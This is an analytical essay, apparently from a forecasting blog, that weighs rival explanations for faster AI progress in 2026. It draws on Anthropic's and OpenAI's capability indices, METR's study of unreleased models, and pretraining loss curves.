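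On CyberGym, Mythos Preview looks like one more step in a steady series, but in the Firefox test, where a model has to turn known browser crashes into an attack, it succeeds eight times as often as Opus 4.8. With partial credit, the gap shrinks from 62 percentage points to 18. Almost every complete attack also relied on the same two bugs, so the score depends heavily on whether a model can exploit them. The Firefox success rates therefore exaggerate the underlying step, just as all-or-nothing scoring made arithmetic look like an emergent ability. Someone defending a browser would still care most about complete attacks.

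Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious software flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so much of the increase may come from far more spending on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but the program's maintainers had already searched the code with several other AI tools.

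Hacking ability can jump by seven months while general ability jumps by less, because a company can improve one skill faster than the rest. Todd's best guess is that the AECI gives more weight than the public index to programming and to long tasks done without help. That would explain why the AECI falls between the other two measures.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

By the end of April, people who agreed that Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend line still disagreed about why. The main explanations, most of which Todd sets out, lead to different predictions about the models that came next.

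| Explanation | Prediction for later releases |
|---|---|
| Chance | The next model of the same size falls back to the old line |
| Catching up with OpenAI | Anthropic stays level with the public frontier and improves at the frontier's rate |
| An unusually large training run | Models of the new size stay about as far above the line, and smaller ones stay on it |
| Faster research | Models of every size move further and further above the line |

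Todd adds that AI may be learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own errors. That would also produce a growing lead, mostly on tests of such tasks. He finds chance, catching up and a large training run more plausible than either explanation that involves lasting acceleration.

Faster research mattered most to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. The company gave four reasons for thinking that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. From interviews with its researchers, it traced the gains it could identify to human work done without much help from earlier models. The bend in the trend reflected the models that helped to build Mythos Preview, so it could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. Several discoveries by the model that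 were first claimed to be major proved less significant when examined. Although staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power.

Outsiders can't check the interviews, and Anthropic admits that they are both its most direct evidence and the hardest for it to substantiate. The calculation is easier to assess, and sceptics would lower its numbers further. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt put the true gain in productivity nearer 1.6 times than four. Todd estimates that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. Even that gain comes from using Mythos Preview, and the models that helped to build it were weaker, so they can hardly explain a doubling.

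The human research that Anthropic credits could explain the jump by itself. A new method, like a larger model, should produce a one-time rise, but it should also eventually improve the smaller models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 showed no sign of such an improvement.

In June, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5, which it sells to the public with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview, and took this as evidence that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. It released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Opus 5's AECI was 162.1 and Mythos 5's was 161.3, scores that Anthropic calls statistically indistinguishable.

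These results make chance a poor explanation, since a lucky score should not recur two months later. But they are not fully independent, because if the internal benchmarks happen to favour models like Mythos Preview, they will favour its successor as well.

A level shift fits the summer's scores best. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. Opus 5, released 45 days after Mythos 5, scored 0.8 points higher, but the line rose by 1.7 points in that time, so the lead over the line shrank slightly. A lasting increase in slope should have made the lead grow.

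Opus 5 is hard to reconcile with the view that size alone explains the jumps. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the trend line, but Opus 5, released eight weeks after Opus 4.8, matched Mythos 5. This jump within the Opus range was about as large as the one in April. The new methods may have finally reached the smaller models, or Opus 5 may be bigger than its predecessors. Anthropic did not regard the jump as a further change of slope, but called the picture inconclusive.

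The scores were too imprecise for a firmer answer. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled on 7 April, its best model would have gained about 4 extra points by 24 July. The 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3, which is too wide to detect a difference of that size. A firmer answer would have required dated scores from inside the company, like those METR examined that autumn.

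## What unreleased models add to the picture

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic and studied benchmark scores for models that the public could not use. These scores fill in the months between releases. OpenAI and Anthropic then published internal data, on 22 November and 4 December. The new figures make it hard to explain Anthropic's gains in 2026 as a single step in April, but they don't show what caused the gains.

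### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. For the unreleased models, it therefore relied largely on Anthropic's own test results.

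METR added several of these unreleased models, and early versions of others, to Anthropic's series of AECI scores, under labels such as Model 2, Model 3 Early and Model 4. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

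The interval is valid only if METR's main method is right. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The models may have improved at a different rate on work without clear right answers.

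When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and put the true figure closer to 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are misleading and the true figure would be closer to 1.9.

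Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the published part of the case, which is mainly the AECI analysis and other estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden part makes a stronger case than the public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.) That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

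METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named a preferred explanation, but it is redacted, and readers see only the words "redacted non-AI factor".

### One step or a steeper slope

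With only the released models, a reader could still argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then resumed their old pace. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that view but says it was valid at the time. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Peter Wildeford goes further and writes that the acceleration is visible only when those models are included. That is too strong, because the system card for a recent Haiku model, from Anthropic's smallest line, had already put the ratio at about 1.7. The unreleased models raised that estimate only to 1.9, and they matter more for the shape of the curve.

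Anthropic's December figures include three models from August, September and November that it had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the scores. Only scores from the same publication are comparable, because the scale has changed since the summer. Fable 5 now has an AECI of 169.9, while Anthropic gave the same underlying model 161.3 in July.

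If Anthropic had returned to its old rate after the step in April, its models would have gained about 15 points a year from Fable 5's score in June. The table shows how far above that line later models scored.

| Month, 2026 | Released model | Points above the old rate | Unreleased model | Points above the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 2.2 | 175.8 | 3.4 |
| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 3.7 | 181.8 | 8.1 |
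| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 3.1 | 186.3 | 10.0 |

The released models stay two to four points above the line, which a slightly low score for Fable 5 could explain by chance, without any change of slope. The unreleased models move steadily away from the line, as expected if the slope had changed. If each score has a margin of error of about four points, as Anthropic's scores did earlier in the year, the difference between two scores has a margin of about six. A 10-point lead is hard to explain as noise, though the August lead could easily be noise.

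The unreleased September model also makes the latest step look more gradual. 机器之心 describes the 6.9 points between Fable 5.2 and the November model as a significant jump, larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But the September model is 2.4 points above Fable 5.2 and 4.5 below the November model. Anyone who follows only the public releases may never see this intermediate model.

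### Two kinds of date on one chart

Part of the unreleased models' lead comes from how they are dated. A released model appears on the chart weeks after the company built it, while an unreleased one appears with little or no delay. This makes the chart's slope steeper even if progress is steady, as any shrinking release delay would.

The size of this effect depends on the delay, and one case gives a rough idea of it. In a summary published on 9 November, METR (2026) identified Model 3 Early as a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations of that model to 23 September, 47 days earlier. Anthropic's old rate would add 2 points in that time. Subtracting those 2 points from the November model's lead still leaves about 8 points.

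The effect on METR's ratio could be relatively larger. If the last model in a one-year series has no delay and the earlier ones have 47 days, the chart shows almost 14 months of progress in 12. That would raise a true ratio of 1.7 to 1.9, which is as much as adding the unreleased models raised it. The calculation is crude, because a fitted line depends on all its points and delays vary between models, but it suggests that the extra models are better evidence that the slope changed than that the ratio is 1.9 instead of 1.7.

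METR's own tests give some independent support for one of these points. Using API access from Anthropic, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a test in which the model has to speed up the training of a small language model.

### A step and a steeper slope

The unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no change in the rate of progress, but they do not rule out a jump followed by faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had expected a large gain from Mythos Preview's bigger size, then a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's researchers began to use it.

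To test this, dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and fitted a line with a break at Mythos. The line jumped at the break, and its slope afterward was 1.63 times the earlier slope. A second fit, in which the faster progress did not begin until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, gave a ratio of 1.69. Both fits follow the data quite well, but dprkay did not report a formal comparison with METR's version.

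The two versions lead to nearly the same forecast. dprkay puts the slope of the recent Mythos models at 27 to 29 points a year, and METR's trend rises by about 29. The versions differ mostly in how fast Anthropic was improving before April and how much of the gain came at once. A forecaster who believed in a single step with no change of slope would expect a gain of only about 15 points in the next year.

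dprkay points out a problem with attributing the acceleration in the refit to Mythos Preview. If access to the model made research faster, the effect should have taken a while to appear, because researchers need time to learn what a new tool can do, and improvements to pretraining might take three to six months to reach a finished model. But the slope steepens as soon as Mythos arrives, which fits better if an earlier model started the acceleration: Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, close to the start of METR's faster period.

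The jump itself also needs an explanation, because METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, yet Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, its near contemporary. dprkay suggests that the compute for Mythos Preview may have been on trend while the compute for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 was below trend. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each. It did not list those models, so the disclosure does not show how unusual the Mythos Preview run was.

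Another of dprkay's trend lines, which leaves out the known Mythos models, is less reliable. Its slope is 34.8 points a year, which would mean that Opus models are catching up with Mythos models, perhaps because Anthropic trains new Opus models on Mythos output. But dprkay seems to have counted Model 3 as an Opus model, and METR later identified Model 3 Early as Mythos 5.2, so at least one high score is in the wrong group.

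dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The error bars are wide enough that this could also be noise around a single straight line after October 2025.

### Did each company speed up once?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more serious challenge, accepting that Anthropic sped up but doubting that AI-assisted research was the reason. The Shortform is a running thread, and this argument appeared in it after METR's assessment.

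nostalgebraist observes that the break of 2024, when the public frontier's pace roughly doubled, was really an acceleration in OpenAI's models, which then led the field for so long that the industry's trend and OpenAI's were almost the same thing. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. Their slope doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in ordinary ECI scores, without unreleased models or Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Since Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, it is also faster after both, and has now overtaken OpenAI.

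Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, at different times. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's later doubling, in addition to the gains from reasoning training that caused OpenAI's, one might expect some company to have sped up twice. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI and got the same benefit. This would also help explain METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers, because the industry's earlier rate already included OpenAI's faster progress.

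The argument is strongest for the start of the acceleration. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced late 2025, and its 80% figure was for the *current* speed-up. Late reasoning training could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have become its main cause during 2026.

Anthropic's earlier scores fit poorly with nostalgebraist's explanation, though. On the December scale, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 132.9, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model, released in February 2025, scored 140.5. That is a gain of 7.6 points in four months, or about 23 a year, well before METR's break. Reasoning training was clearly helping Anthropic by then, so the explanation holds only if the company used it on a modest scale until late 2025. That is possible, but Anthropic has not published how much reinforcement learning it did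 in each period.

If Anthropic sped up because it was catching up on reasoning training, its pace should stay steady at the faster rate, or slow once the new method's easiest gains are gone. If the cause was research assistance from ever better models, the pace should keep rising. The three unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or about 42 a year, which would be a further acceleration, but two scores three months apart are far too noisy to establish one.

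### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure that doesn't rely on benchmarks. He gave the *log-perplexity* of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own software that the models had not seen in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki published them anyway because he wants companies to agree on limits they would not exceed until they could monitor their models better.

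Log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss, describes a *base model*, which has finished pretraining but has not yet had reinforcement learning. As the base model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

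A perfect predictor would score zero. A model that always gives the right token a 40% chance scores 0.92, and one that always gives it 50% scores 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as these examples do, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40% to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since widened this estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news item *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

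Log-perplexity avoids several of the distortions that affect launch results. It has no S-shaped scale and is far from its floor. Every model is scored on the same text, so the company cannot choose a favourable test for each launch, and no harness or effort setting affects the result.

Dating the models is still a problem. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a chart that places models by release or evaluation date, and METR's fit uses release dates. A base model may have existed for months before either date. OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month. That gap is about ten weeks of progress at METR's faster rate. METR left the unreleased model out of its fit, which avoids putting an internal date at the end of a series of release dates.

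A company can also build several products on one base model, which makes pretraining progress look slower than it was when judged by release dates. GPT-4o (May 2024) and o1 both had a log-perplexity of about 0.904, and o3 (April 2025) had 0.902. Such similar figures suggest that all three used the same base model or close relatives. On the chart, they look like eleven months in which pretraining barely improved. But OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, which scored 0.876, two months before o3, so it had a better base model and built o3 on an older or smaller one. The flat stretch before 2026 therefore reflects OpenAI's choice of base models as well as its progress in pretraining.

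### Two years of work at once?

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR overlooked the most ordinary explanation for the bend. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, the improvements had been accumulating out of sight, and OpenAI released them together once it had fixed its problems.

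A backlog alone should produce a level shift, but METR's steep line continues until November. gw explains this with a *compute overhang*. OpenAI's computing power had kept growing while its pretraining runs had not, so once the problems were solved it could do several runs in quick succession, each much larger than the last. Outside estimates put a very large run at three to four months, which fits within the five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra.

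The released figures allow a rough test. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, log-perplexity fell by 0.143 in 30 months. If that progress had happened evenly inside OpenAI, the rate would have been 0.057 a year, or 2.6 times METR's earlier slope of 0.022. A large part of the sevenfold acceleration could therefore be a change in when the gains reached a product. But the even rate is still well above the earlier slope, so either any backlog of unreleased gains grew faster than the earlier rate of progress, or the larger runs of 2026 produced part of the gain.

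gw offers this as the explanation to beat and does not insist that it is true. It does make a prediction, which is that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its spare computing power. The unreleased November model gives no sign of that yet.

### Loss and ability

The drop in log-perplexity has had surprisingly little effect on OpenAI's capability scores. Neither the ECI nor the MCI, METR's own capability index, changes slope in early 2026.

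Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens to a model after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, concludes that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

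In a research note of 5 December, METR suggests a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use extra output. A model with a mediocre base can do well on a benchmark if it has learned to reason productively for thousands of words before answering. The ECI and MCI allow such reasoning, while log-perplexity tests only the prediction of the next token. METR reviews its research notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

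The AECI scores of OpenAI's models fit the idea fairly well. From GPT-4o to o3, they rose by 22 points in 11 months, or 24 a year, while the loss hardly moved. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they rose by 27.4 points in 19 months, or 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. Better reasoning produced most of the earlier gain, and better pretraining probably contributed much more to the later gain. If so, the roughly straight ECI line combines two uneven sources of progress that happened to come one after the other. A break in one source is then poor evidence of a break in overall ability, and a straight overall line does not show that each source is steady.

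### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published the loss curve of its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or by about 0.018 a year. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. From there, the answer again depends on which models one includes:

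- With released models only, the loss fell to 0.237 by the launch of Fable 5.2 in November, a rate of 0.022 a year.
- With the unreleased November model, it fell to 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year.

The second rate uses one public date and one internal date. Counting from Mythos Preview's internal date, 24 February, lowers it to about 0.035, still nearly twice the early rate. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had not been as flat before.

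The loss of Anthropic's models apparently fell faster, which is useful evidence on nostalgebraist's argument. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Late reasoning training could therefore raise Anthropic's AECI scores, but it should not make the loss fall faster. If the loss did fall faster, Anthropic was also getting better at pretraining, and reasoning training cannot be the whole explanation for 2026. Reasoning training could still account for most of the rise in AECI scores, because nobody has published a reliable conversion from loss to capability.

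Kaplan also doubts that loss figures would stay trustworthy if companies agreed to limits based on them. A developer could make its loss look worse, for example by changing the final phase of pretraining, without harming the finished product. It would lose almost nothing by doing so, because customers don't choose a model for its loss. Making a model look worse on the ECI is harder, because the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results.

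### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company said it saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

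If the index is accurate, Google is the clearest case of steady progress that looks like a jump at release. With Gemini 4 Argon, its customers saw nearly eight months of gains at once, most of which Google's staff had already seen accumulate.

About seven weeks later, the company's account had changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, which would leave the overall rate unchanged. Or the pace may have picked up after October. But Kavukcuoglu had a commercial reason to make Google's progress sound impressive, and a dated series of scores from the index would be much better evidence than either statement.

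Outsiders may soon have a better way to check such claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the companies and test unreleased models, according to 机器之心. The dates of those tests will be particularly useful because companies have begun to slow down deliberately. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At 29 AECI points a year, six weeks is a little over 3 points of progress. The release record would look the same if Anthropic had instead finished the model on time and held it back for six weeks.
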